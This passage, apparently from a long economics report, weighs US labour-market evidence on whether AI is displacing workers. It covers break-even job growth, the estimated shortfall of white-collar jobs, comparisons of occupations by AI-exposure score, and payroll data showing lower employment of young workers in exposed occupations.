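By this method, at most about 0.3 points of unemployment could be hidden, rather than a full point. The four-year comparison also changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics applied the correction to every month back to April 2020 in its *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects*. The same method puts participation in November 2022 at about 61.7 percent, slightly below the rate four years later. The method assumes that the errors in the population's make-up were the same throughout, which the bureau acknowledges is a simplification.

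The remaining 0.3 points are about half a million people, and many of them are not hidden unemployed either. Baby boomers are retiring, which lowers participation every year regardless of the job market. Immigrants tend to be of working age, so when fewer arrive, the share of adults who work also falls. Employ America's *Estimating Implied Breakeven Nonfarm Payroll Growth Using the Household Survey* (2026) removes most of the effect of ageing by looking only at people aged 25 to 54. In March 2026, 80.7 percent of them had a job, the same as the average for 2024.

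The survey also asks people outside the labour force whether they want a job. The number who said yes fell from 5.6 million in November 2022 to 5.5 million in November 2026. Over the same period, the number who had stopped looking because they believed there was no work for them fell from 405,000 to 328,000. If we count everyone who wants a job as unemployed, the unemployment rate rose from 6.8 to 7.0 percent, a slightly smaller increase than the official one.

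These checks would still miss people such as a 61-year-old bookkeeper who loses her job to software, retires earlier than she had planned and tells the interviewer she no longer wants to work, because none of these measures counts her as unemployed.

### Why few new jobs can go with falling unemployment

Break-even job growth is the number of jobs a country must add each month to keep its unemployment rate steady. It depends on how fast the labour force grows. When the labour force is not growing, unemployment will not rise even if employers add no jobs.

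The household survey's population aged 16 and over grew by 117,000 in November 2026. If 61.8 percent of the newcomers join the labour force and 96 percent of those find work, employers need to add

117,000 × 0.618 × 0.96 ≈ 69,000 jobs

But if ageing also lowers participation by 0.2 points a year, it removes about 46,000 people from the labour force each month and cuts break-even growth to around 25,000 jobs.

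Estimates of break-even growth differ because nobody knows how many people are arriving and leaving. Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou, of the Dallas branch of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, used data on unauthorised immigration up to December 2025. In *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, they found that break-even growth peaked at about 250,000 jobs a month in 2023 and averaged −3,000 between August and December 2025. *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?* (Wolfers, 2026) lists other current estimates: 77,000 from the Kansas City Fed, 20,000 from researchers at Brookings and the American Enterprise Institute, and 5,000 from staff at the Federal Reserve Board. The St. Louis Fed's *Breakeven Employment Growth* (2026) gives a range from 15,000 to 87,000.

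Estimates of net migration to the United States in 2025 differ by 35,000 to 59,000 people a month, enough to change break-even growth by 20,000 to 35,000 jobs a month. Kolko's *Four takeaways from the new Census population estimates* cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that 408,000 more people arrived than left. The Brookings and American Enterprise Institute researchers estimated that 10,000 to 295,000 more people left than arrived. For 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026) puts net migration between −890,000 and −340,000. At the midpoint of that range, the US population would shrink.

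The past year's figures fit the lower estimates of break-even job growth better. Employers added about 800,000 jobs in the year to October 2026, or roughly 67,000 a month, and the number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000 in the year to November. If break-even growth had been 77,000 jobs a month, unemployment should have risen slightly. The figures come from different surveys, and unemployment started from a high level in November 2025, so they are not enough to determine whether break-even growth is 20,000 a month or zero.

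State data also support the idea that slow workforce growth brings slow job growth. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board found that employment fell more often in states whose populations grew slowly, according to Axios' *Rock-bottom immigration rates leave mark on U.S. economy* (2026). They expect employment to fall more often nationally too, even if unemployment is stable. In Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026), two economists on the board's staff say that one or more monthly losses of up to 100,000 jobs in 2026 would not be unusual. November's loss of 6,000 jobs is well within that range.

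A shortage of workers cannot be the whole explanation, though, because employers who are short of workers usually raise pay. Hourly earnings rose by only 3.0 percent in the year to November, while Rainey puts inflation at 3.7 percent, so the average worker's pay bought less than a year earlier. The chief economist of the jobs site Glassdoor, quoted in Lichtenberg's *Welcome to the new zero* (2026), called it the slowest pay growth since May 2021. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics told clients that the economy was at or close to full employment and that hardly anyone was left to hire. But weak pay growth suggests that employers also want fewer workers. Wolfers offers one reason unrelated to AI, which is that immigrants also create jobs, so fewer immigrants means fewer jobs.

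Because break-even job growth is low, monthly job growth close to zero, which would have been alarming in 2023, is no longer evidence that AI is replacing workers. But a falling unemployment rate is less reassuring than it would be in a country with a growing workforce. If AI removed some jobs while a similar number of workers retired or emigrated, unemployment would stay roughly where it was. At the pace Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs estimated in June, AI would reduce employment by at most 180,000 jobs a year. Even if nobody who missed out on one of those jobs found other work, the unemployment rate would be only about 0.1 percentage points higher.

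### The missing white-collar jobs

Some researchers look for AI's effects by comparing employment with what earlier trends would predict. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and RAISE US, a group that a former US commerce secretary co-founded, found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with about 33.4 million if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 growth path (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs. They name AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom.

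The gap of 1.5 million is the difference between a count and a projection, and the projection extends almost seven years beyond the data behind it. Small changes to the projection move the gap a long way:

| Baseline | White-collar jobs expected now | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The 2005–19 path | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| The same path, growing half a percentage point a year more slowly from 2020 | 32.3 million | 0.4 million |
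| No growth since April 2023 | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |
| Growth since April 2023 as fast as in the rest of the economy | 33.8 million | 1.9 million |

The last row uses an assumed total of about 123 million jobs in the rest of the economy in April 2023, so a gain of 4.4 million is growth of 3.6 percent. There would be no gap if the path had grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly than it did from 2005 to 2019. A path starting in 2010 would probably be steeper and make the gap larger, because office employers were then still replacing jobs cut in the recession.

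The choice of April 2023 as a starting point also matters. If the projected path rises by about 1 percent a year, it was at roughly 32.3 million white-collar jobs that month, compared with about 32.6 million actual jobs. The later decline would then have first returned employment to the projected path and then taken it below.

White-collar work is also hard to define by sector. In February, Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) treated finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services as the core white-collar sectors. Professional and business services include many cleaners, security guards and temporary warehouse staff, while an accountant at a hospital counts under health care. If the November report divides the economy in the same way, some of its missing jobs are not office jobs.

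White-collar employment did fall while the rest of the economy grew, and comparing the two produces the largest gap in the table. The report also found that entry-level jobs made up a smaller share of job advertisements in industries where AI is widespread. In the year to June 2026, that share was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed. The baselines cannot show how many of the missing jobs would exist without AI, because each row of the table compares actual employment with a different guess at what it would otherwise have been.

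The 1.5 million missing jobs also do not mean that 1.5 million more people are unemployed. If that many more people were looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about 0.9 percentage points higher. Only 2.4 percent of graduates aged 25 and over are unemployed, so most of the people who would have held these jobs must be doing something other than looking for work, perhaps working in one of the 4.4 million jobs that other industries added.

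### Output per hour and labour's share of income

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour would rise quickly, because firms would produce as much with fewer hours of work. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in non-farm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is faster than the roughly 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, but close to the average since the late 1940s. In a March 2026 presentation, Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, attributed part of the strong productivity growth to AI (Levanon 2026).

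For unemployment to rise from 4 to 10 percent with an unchanged labour force, employment would have to fall by 6.25 percent. If output stayed the same, output per worker would have to rise by 6.7 percent. Over the three and a half years to May 2030, the late end of Amodei's forecast, that would add nearly 2 points a year to normal productivity growth, bringing it to about 4 percent. Nothing like this has happened so far. If output also grew, as Amodei would surely expect, productivity would have to rise even faster.

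The test is much less useful for smaller effects. If AI had taken over all the work of the 1.5 million white-collar jobs missing since April 2023, with no loss of output, productivity growth would have been less than 0.3 percentage points a year faster, because those jobs are 0.9 percent of employment. Annual productivity growth normally varies by more than that, so it isn't enough to confirm or rule out a loss of this size.

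Labour's share of income is the proportion of the country's income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of businesses and property. Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 may become the first year since records began in 1929 in which they are below half (International Business Times, 2026, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*). One would expect this share to fall if machines did more of the work and their owners received the money.

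The share falls whenever real pay grows more slowly than output per hour. A rough calculation with the latest annual changes in pay, prices and productivity gives

3.0 − 3.7 − 2.1 = −2.8 percent

If labour's share is about half, this is a fall of around 1.4 points in a year. The estimate is approximate because consumer prices differ from the prices of everything the country produces, and hourly earnings leave out benefits. Still, it shows that the fall comes more from weak pay growth than from rapid productivity growth, because productivity is rising at an ordinary pace.

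Several things besides automation could lower labour's share of income. It was already falling in the 2000s, long before generative AI. The AI boom could also lower it without replacing any workers. If chip makers earn enormous profits from selling equipment to data centres, total income rises by more than wages do, and labour's share falls.

### What is too small to see

The payroll and household surveys have become less precise since 2022. In its November 2022 release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the threshold for a statistically significant monthly change at about 100,000 jobs in the payroll survey and about 500,000 employed people in the household survey. Its more recent thresholds are 136,000 and 600,000.

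The first payroll estimates also change a great deal. The bureau revises each month's number twice to include late replies from employers. Its report for October 2026 put September's gain at 60,000 jobs, and its next monthly report cut that to 3,000. Once a year it also adjusts the whole series to match nearly complete tax records. The annual revision cut the total gain for 2025 from 584,000 jobs to 181,000. That reduction of 403,000 is more than twice Briggs's estimated AI effect over a year.

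The federal government shutdown in autumn 2025 also prevented the October household survey, so that month has no unemployment rate. Researchers who follow the same people from month to month to see who loses or finds a job cannot link September to October or October to November. The shutdown also disrupted the survey of hires and departures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later raised its estimate of hires in October 2025 by 219,000 and lowered its estimate of job openings by 221,000.

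Normal turnover is far larger than any plausible current effect of AI. If AI prevented 15,000 hires a month, that would be 0.3 percent of the 5.4 million people employers hire each month. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026), hires fell by 104,000, about seven times as many, between September and October 2026, with no sign that anything important had happened. At Briggs's figure of 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month, AI would take 20 to 30 months to add about 300,000 unemployed people, the household survey's margin of error, even if none of them found other work.

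## Comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI

A loss of office jobs can go unnoticed in national totals when other jobs are growing. Many economists therefore rank occupations by how much of their work AI could do, and compare how workers near the top and bottom of the ranking have fared. Most comparisons that cover workers of all ages find little or no difference. Either AI has eliminated few jobs so far, or the rankings and data are too crude to show the losses.

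### How the scores work

Eloundou and colleagues rate each task by whether a language model could halve the time it takes. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published a different kind of score in 2021, before ChatGPT. They took ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, and surveyed about 2,000 online gig workers on how each use related to 52 human abilities in the government's occupational database. That gave every ability an AI score. An occupation's score is then a weighted average:

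occupation's score = sum of (ability's AI score × its weight in the job) ÷ sum of the weights

Each ability's weight reflects how often the job calls for it and how much it matters there. For example, if a job needs only reading (AI score 0.9, weight 3) and lifting (AI score 0.1, weight 1), its score is (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) ÷ 4 = 0.7. *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025), a study for the Economic Innovation Group, lists genetic counsellors and financial examiners among the most exposed on this measure, and dancers and construction helpers among the least. A high score may mean that AI will replace people in a job or that it will help them.

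Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic started from records of Claude use. A task counts only if people used Claude for it at work often enough (at least 100 times in the sample) and Eloundou and colleagues had given it at least 0.5. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, spell out the score for a task that passes both tests:

task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × share of uses in which people handed the task over to Claude

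A task that people hand over to AI 60 percent of the time scores 0.8. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time workers spend on each task. Computer programmers score highest, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers score 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, score zero.

Steele and Cruz compared seven exposure scores and found that the average occupation gets 0.08 on Anthropic's and 0.50 on Frey and Osborne's. The scores measure different things, so a score of 0.3 means little by itself. Researchers mostly use the scores to rank occupations.

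### Court reporters, paralegals and other disagreements

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rated the tasks of 923 occupations again with seven newer AI models. They gave the models recent news and research about AI, along with facts about working conditions, and made each model identify the part of a task that takes up most of the time. They then combined the seven ratings so that the result followed actual Claude use as closely as possible. Some occupations moved a long way from the scores that GPT-4 had given them for Eloundou and colleagues in 2023:

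| Occupation | Score from 2023 | Score from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Court reporters turn speech into text, which may be why GPT-4 put them near the top of the 2023 exposure scores. But they have to do it live, and Mouchel and colleagues found that scores fell most in occupations that depend on physical work or real-time interaction. A study using the 2023 scores would treat court reporters as some of the workers most at risk from AI, while on the 2026 scores they are slightly below average. Most occupations moved much less, and the two rankings are still similar, with a correlation of 0.91.

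The number of workers counted as exposed depends far more on the scoring method than the ranking of occupations does. Eloundou and colleagues give half credit to tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software or the ability to handle images, which are about 41 percent of all tasks. With half credit, 36.2 million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5, compared with 5.5 million with no credit and 74.1 million with full credit. Data can't show which weight is right, because the choice depends on how much unbuilt software should count today.

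The choice of measure also affects how exposed an individual occupation appears. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates occupations by how feasible it would be to train AI on their tasks through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with feedback. Graphic designers, actuaries and cost estimators score between 44 and 54 on this index, but zero on the strictest version of the Eloundou score, which counts only what a language model can do alone.

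Scores based on use have a different weakness because they depend on who the users are. People in computer and mathematical occupations are 3.4 percent of US workers, but their kind of work accounts for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of business use. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) makes ten versions of a usage-based score from different releases of Claude data and from Microsoft's Copilot, then runs the same employment comparison with each version on 13.1 million survey records from 2015 to 2024.

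In the earliest consumer data from Claude, a one standard deviation increase in exposure was associated with a 0.12 percentage point fall in employment. The fall was 0.22 points in the latest consumer data, while in Claude's business data higher exposure was associated with a rise in employment. Yin and Ogut adjusted the scores to match the mix of occupations in the workforce. The estimated decline based on Anthropic's data shrank by 93 percent and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimate based on Copilot, whose users are more like the overall workforce, shrank by 42 percent and remained statistically significant. There may therefore be a modest decline in employment in exposed occupations that a Claude-based ranking detects poorly.

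Researchers can guard against a bad ranking by repeating their analysis with several scores, but this helps less when the scores share inputs. Anthropic's score, for example, is zero for every task that Eloundou and colleagues rated as unexposed, so the two are bound to agree to some extent. Researchers at Brookings and the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, compared exposure with raw Claude use and found little correlation.

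### Unemployment in more and less exposed jobs

Eckhardt and Goldschlag used the Felten score to divide workers in the household survey into five groups, counting unemployed people under their last occupation. The Stanford SIEPR brief extended their calculation into 2026. The table shows how much the unemployment rate rose after 2022, in percentage points.

| Period | Most exposed fifth | Least exposed fifth | Difference |
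|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2025 | 0.30 | 0.94 | −0.64 |
| 2022 to 2026 | 0.77 | 0.85 | −0.08 |

Unemployment rose more for the least exposed workers than for the most exposed, by about three times as much up to early 2025 and by slightly more over the longer period. If AI were putting people out of work, one would expect the opposite. But the difference nearly vanished within about a year. If the two calculations start from the same level, unemployment after early 2025 rose by almost half a point among the most exposed workers and fell slightly among the least exposed. Part of this could be chance, because the sampling error for a fifth of the survey sample is more than twice that for the whole, or about 0.4 points in a single month. Still, a comparison that starts in 2022 does not show the recent relative rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers.

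Equal percentage-point increases in unemployment are also slightly worse news for exposed workers than they seem, because exposed workers are better paid and better educated, and their unemployment rate usually moves less when the economy changes, as college graduates' rate did in 1965. In an ordinary slowdown, one would expect the least exposed fifth to do clearly worse, as it did up to early 2025.

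Eckhardt and Goldschlag also checked whether exposed workers were leaving the labour force or changing occupation, which the unemployment rate can miss. They followed people for a year and found that the most exposed were the least likely to leave the labour force, and that this had hardly changed since 2022. Exposed workers changed occupation more often than others, but no more often than before, and their moves into less exposed work were well below the 2018 level.

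Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the analysis with five AI exposure scores. With three of them, unemployment among the most exposed workers did not rise relative to everyone else's between 2022–23 and 2024–25. The relative increase was about 0.2 percentage points with the GPT-4 version of the Eloundou score and about 0.3 points with a similar score by Andrea Eisfeldt and colleagues. Both scores are based on language models' ratings of tasks. Eckhardt and Goldschlag stress that the differences are small and do not show that AI was the cause.

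Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of workers with the highest scores on their own measure of AI exposure with the 30 percent who score zero. The gap in unemployment rates between the two groups had widened slightly since ChatGPT's release, but the change was not statistically significant. They estimated that their method would detect a widening of about one percentage point. A recession for office workers as bad as that of 2007–09, which doubled national unemployment, would raise the top group's rate from 3 to 6 percent, which the method would easily detect.

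Meng and Chen re-estimated this comparison with data to January 2026 and found that the gap had widened by 0.21 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.15 to +0.58. The top of that range would mean about 250,000 more unemployed people in the most exposed quarter of the labour force, which would add 0.15 percentage points to the national rate.

A small effect on unemployment doesn't rule out large job losses over several years, because most people who lose a job soon stop being unemployed. Meng and Chen assume that a quarter of displaced workers become unemployed and that 45 percent of those leave unemployment each month. If AI displaced 100,000 people a month, 25,000 would become unemployed each month, and the number unemployed would level off at 25,000 ÷ 0.45, or about 56,000. After 39 months, 3.9 million people would have lost a job to AI, but only about 56,000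 of them would be unemployed. The rest would be in other jobs or outside the labour force.

Massenkoff and McCrory found a possible effect on hiring. Each month about 2 percent of people aged 22 to 25 start a new job in an occupation with no exposure, and this has been stable. The rate of starting in the most exposed occupations has fallen by about half a percentage point, mostly since 2024. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, this rate was 14 percent lower than in 2022, a drop they call "just barely" significant. They found no such decline among workers over 25. Young people not hired into these occupations may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to university, and surveys often misrecord job changes. This is weak evidence on its own, though payroll records show a larger gap, of 19 percent, in young workers' employment.

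### Employment and the mix of occupations

The Budget Lab and Brookings examined whether Americans changed occupations unusually fast in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly changed, and that the share of unemployed people coming from exposed jobs was not rising. The mix of occupations changed slightly faster than it did after the arrival of office computers or the internet, but this faster change began before ChatGPT's release.

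The researchers compare their method to a check that would notice a burning house but miss a small stove fire. A rough calculation supports this. The 1.5 million white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute considers missing are 0.9 percent of US employment, so losing them would change the share of office workers by less than one percentage point over more than three years. Shares by occupation also can't show a firm replacing two junior analysts with one senior analyst and software that does the work of one junior analyst, unless the total number of analysts falls noticeably.

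In 2025, Bharat Chandar, an economist at Stanford, used the household survey and also found fairly stable employment in exposed occupations. He co-wrote the payroll study that found the 19 percent gap among young workers, and the two results are compatible. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 8 percent of the jobs in an occupation, a 19 percent fall in their number reduces its total employment by only about 1.5 percent. In *AI and Labor Markets* (2025), Chandar describes the uncertainty about AI's effects as enormous.

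Programming is the occupation where one would most expect AI to affect employment. A March 2026 study by Leland Crane and Paul Soto of the Federal Reserve Board found that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, but more slowly than before, according to SIEPR's summary. SIEPR also reports that job advertisements for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to mid-2026. This growth makes it hard to argue that AI coding tools have already caused large net job losses, but it does not rule out displacement, because employment might have grown faster without AI.

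Some comparisons do find slower job growth in more exposed occupations. Meng and Chen compared employment growth from May 2022 to May 2025 in 686 occupations, taken from an official survey of employers, with the occupations' exposure on Anthropic's measure. Occupations that were one standard deviation more exposed grew 2.7 percent less, a statistically significant difference. But among occupations in the same broad group, such as office jobs, the difference shrank to 0.7 percent and could easily have been chance.

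The larger figure may mostly reflect an older trend, since exposed occupations also grew 1.6 percent less in the same calculation for 2016 to 2019, though that estimate is not quite statistically significant. But comparing occupations only within broad groups could remove part of a real effect. If AI reduced employment in all office jobs about equally, comparing one office job with another would not show it.

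Other signs of decline appear in particular places and kinds of work. The California Unemployment AI Tracker, which uses the state's records of benefit claims, shows more claims from highly exposed workers who are highly educated, live in the San Francisco area or work in technology. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* notes that the tracker's creators do not attribute this to AI alone. Steele and Cruz cite a study by Demirci and colleagues in which freelance job postings in writing and programming fell by about 21 percent. The unemployment comparisons would mostly miss such a loss, because freelancers who are short of work still count as employed.

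The evidence from Europe is similarly unclear. Unemployment among people aged 15 to 24 in the euro area was 15.1 percent in early 2026, 0.6 percentage points above its 2023 average. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) quotes the European Central Bank as saying that the evidence did not yet justify attributing this kind of pattern to generative AI or remote work.

### What the null results leave possible

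*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) used the household survey to test whether young people in exposed office jobs had become less likely to be employed, relative to older colleagues and to less exposed jobs. It found no such change, but it could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.8 percentage points. By a common rule, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times as large as its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary between samples. The standard error here was 0.3 points.

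Meng and Chen applied this reasoning to total employment, asking whether the null results rule out an extreme case in which employers cut jobs to match every hour that AI saved. Workers report saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours, so this would mean cutting about 2.3 to 3.6 million jobs.

The calculation is easiest to follow for the comparison based on Chandar's, which covers late 2022 to early 2025:

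1. The most exposed quarter of occupations scores 0.31 higher on Anthropic's measure than the least exposed quarter.
2. If workers' time with AI rises in proportion to the score, people in the most exposed quarter spend about 11 percentage points more of their working time with AI.
3. Workers save roughly 0.35 hours for every hour they spend with AI, so those in the most exposed quarter save about 4 percent more of their hours.
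4. If employers had turned all of this into job cuts, employment in the most exposed quarter would have fallen by about 4 percent relative to the least exposed.
5. The data show a relative increase of 0.6 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −5 to +6 percent.

A 4 percent fall is inside that interval, so the data cannot rule it out. Expressed per hour of AI use, Meng and Chen's result is compatible with a loss of up to 0.45 hours of employment, while the extreme case requires only 0.35. For the comparison based on the Budget Lab's work, which runs to early 2026, the limit is 0.39 and the extreme case requires 0.36.

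The Budget Lab version is so close to the 0.36 threshold that details of the method can change the result. Meng and Chen first estimated the uncertainty with 499 simulated samples, and a variant that removed an earlier trend seemed to rule out the extreme case. With about two million samples, the limit for that variant was 0.38, again slightly above the threshold, so it no longer ruled out the extreme case.

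In both comparisons, the best estimate is that exposed occupations did slightly better than others, so none of this is evidence that the extreme case happened. The national figures also make the extreme case hard to believe if everyone who lost a job was still looking for work. Those 2.3 to 3.6 million people would be between a third and a half of all unemployed Americans, and without them the unemployment rate in November 2026 would have been between 1.9 and 2.7 percent, lower than in 1953. If so many people did lose their jobs, most must have found other work or left the labour force.

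Assuming that time spent using AI rises in proportion to exposure probably makes the null results look more informative than they are. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, Meng and Chen found that hours spent using AI rose only about 0.23 times as steeply as that assumption implies. With so small a difference in AI use between exposed and unexposed jobs, the most exposed quarter would fall behind by only about 1 percent even if employers turned every saved hour into job cuts. The household survey is unlikely to detect a gap that small. Broad groups may not behave like individual occupations, though, so 0.23 is only a rough guide.

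Meng and Chen also assume that an hour of AI use has the same effect on employment in every occupation, and that AI is the only difference between the groups that affected their growth. They disclose that they chose some details after seeing the results. In the comparison of 686 occupations, excluding the extreme case would require the standard error to fall by between half and two thirds, which normally takes four to eight times as much information. If people use AI more, the effect of turning saved hours into job cuts would be larger and easier to detect.

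The surveys cover only people's own use of AI, so they leave out AI that runs without a worker, such as software that answers a company's customer emails overnight. Brookings reports that 77 percent of business use of Claude through its programming interface was for automation, so such use is probably substantial. The 3.6 million jobs are therefore the most that employers could have cut by using the time workers say they save, and AI could in principle have replaced more people than that.

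Even this ceiling is far below the forecasts of mass unemployment. If 3.6 million more people became unemployed, the unemployment rate would be 6.2 percent. A 10 percent rate implies a 6.25 percent fall in employment. For that to happen, workers who save 0.36 hours per hour of AI use would have to spend about 17 percent of their time using AI, and employers would have to turn all of the savings into job cuts.

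In mid-2026 workers spent about 6 percent of their time using AI, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. If the share keeps rising by the same number of points each year, it will reach 17 percent around 2034. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will get there around the beginning of 2030, shortly before the end of the period in Amodei's forecast. In either case, unemployment would reach 10 percent only if everyone who lost a job kept looking without finding another, and companies produced no more than before. AI agents that work without supervision could bring these dates forward.

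### What a comparison of occupations misses

The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last occupation. If a copywriter loses her job to a chatbot, works in a café for six months and is then laid off, she counts as an unemployed café worker and adds to unemployment in the less exposed group. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's finding that exposed workers rarely move to less exposed jobs suggests that such cases were uncommon up to 2025.

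The comparisons group unemployed people by their last occupation, so they leave out people looking for their first job. Eckhardt and Goldschlag estimate that these new entrants are about 10 percent of the unemployed, which would be nearly 700,000 people in November 2026. They include graduates whom employers might have hired if AI were not doing junior work. But fewer than 1 percent of people aged 22 to 27 have never had a job, so most graduates who cannot find office work will have held some other job, perhaps in a shop, and will be counted under that occupation.

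People in occupations with low exposure scores may also lose their jobs because of AI. Eckhardt and Goldschlag describe a firm with one highly skilled worker, whose job AI can partly do, and two less skilled assistants, whose jobs are not exposed. If AI frees up a third of the skilled worker's time, the firm may give her the assistants' tasks and dismiss one of them. To check for this, they looked at whole industries and found that those with the most exposed workers had steadily added jobs since the pandemic.

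The scores also omit new occupations, because they cover only jobs already in the government's database. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that new kinds of work have contributed to job growth in the past, especially when technology helped workers rather than replacing them. If AI creates jobs that have no score yet, comparing only existing occupations would make its effect on employment look worse than it is.

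Comparing occupations by their average exposure scores may also be the wrong test. Gans and Goldfarb argue that the last few tasks that need a human protect a job. If they are right, occupations with high scores would show little effect until AI could do those tasks too.

Finally, like any difference-in-differences, these comparisons miss an effect that is the same in all occupations. Between 2022 and 2026, unemployment rose by about 0.8 percentage points in both the most and the least exposed fifths of the workforce, and AI could have caused some of that shared increase. For example, if laid-off analysts stopped eating out and waiters lost their jobs as a result, AI would have caused both losses, but the waiters' unemployment would make the estimated effect of AI smaller.

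## Payroll and administrative records on young workers

The household survey is too small to follow young people in particular occupations. It covers 44,000 to 51,000 employed people each month, only about 4,000 of them aged 22 to 25. Payroll companies hold far more records. ADP, the largest in the United States, handles pay for firms that employ over 26 million people, about one in six American workers.

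Three Stanford economists used these records for what is probably the best-known evidence that AI has begun to reduce employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones. They also found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. (Miners used to take canaries underground because gas harmed the birds first.)

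### What the ADP records show

The economists kept only firms with ADP records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and only full-time employees under 70. This left 3.5 to 5 million people a month, of whom 250,000 to 350,000 were aged 22 to 25. ADP gives each job title an occupation code, but about 30 percent of workers have no recorded title. Where they could, the economists filled these gaps with the same person's occupation in another month. They then ranked occupations by the GPT-4 version of the Eloundou score and divided them into fifths.

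These fifths contain very different numbers of jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the main results every month, gives each occupation equal weight, regardless of how many people work in it. In November 2022, the most exposed fifth held 38 percent of the jobs in the dashboard's sample and the least exposed fifth held 6 percent.

| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
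|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| Ages 35 to 49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22 to 25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22 to 25, three less exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

The 19 percent comes from the last two rows. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. If exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, there would have been 110. The shortfall of 21 is 19 percent of 110.

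Growth in other jobs accounts for nearly half of the 19 percent gap, so the number of exposed young workers did not fall by the full 19 percent. Some of that growth may come from young people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs.

By September 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 percent below its late-2022 peak. Employment of young customer service workers fell similarly, while the number of young home health aides has grown faster than the number of older ones. Even among the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, about 30 percent gained young workers, compared with about 60 percent in the least exposed fifth.

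Nela Richardson reported in ADP's *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI was 3 percent lower in July 2026 than a year earlier. July was the 34th month in a row with a year-on-year fall. The fall in June was 4.3 percent. Employment of the same age group in the least exposed jobs was flat in both months.

The July figures show a wider gap among people aged 26 to 30 than among 22- to 25-year-olds. The older group's employment fell by 2.1 percent in highly exposed jobs and rose by 1.8 percent in the least exposed ones. Part of this gap may come from people in the younger group ageing into the older one. Someone who was 24 when ChatGPT came out and never got a junior post in an exposed occupation is now missing from the older group's employment in those jobs.

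### Why the headline went from 13 to 19 percent

The economists' headline figure has risen with each version of the study, but they also changed how they calculate it.

| Version | Data up to | Headline | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Regression adjusting for firm-wide shocks |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Regression adjusting for firm-wide shocks |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Simple comparison |

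The regression compares jobs within the same firm, so it counts only the extra decline in exposed jobs. If an insurer has a bad year and hires a tenth fewer people for every kind of job, the regression leaves out that cut because it affects exposed and less exposed jobs alike. The simple comparison makes no such adjustment. It gave 15 percent with data to July 2025, so on a consistent measure the gap has widened by four points, not six, in eleven months.

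Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now emphasise the simple comparison because it requires no modelling choices. The regression had also become less stable. In August 2025 it showed a fall of 11.7 log points for young workers in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed. (Log points are close to percentages for changes of this size.) When they applied the same rules to newer data with better occupation codes, the fall was only 5.3 log points. If there were no real difference, chance would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about a quarter of the time.

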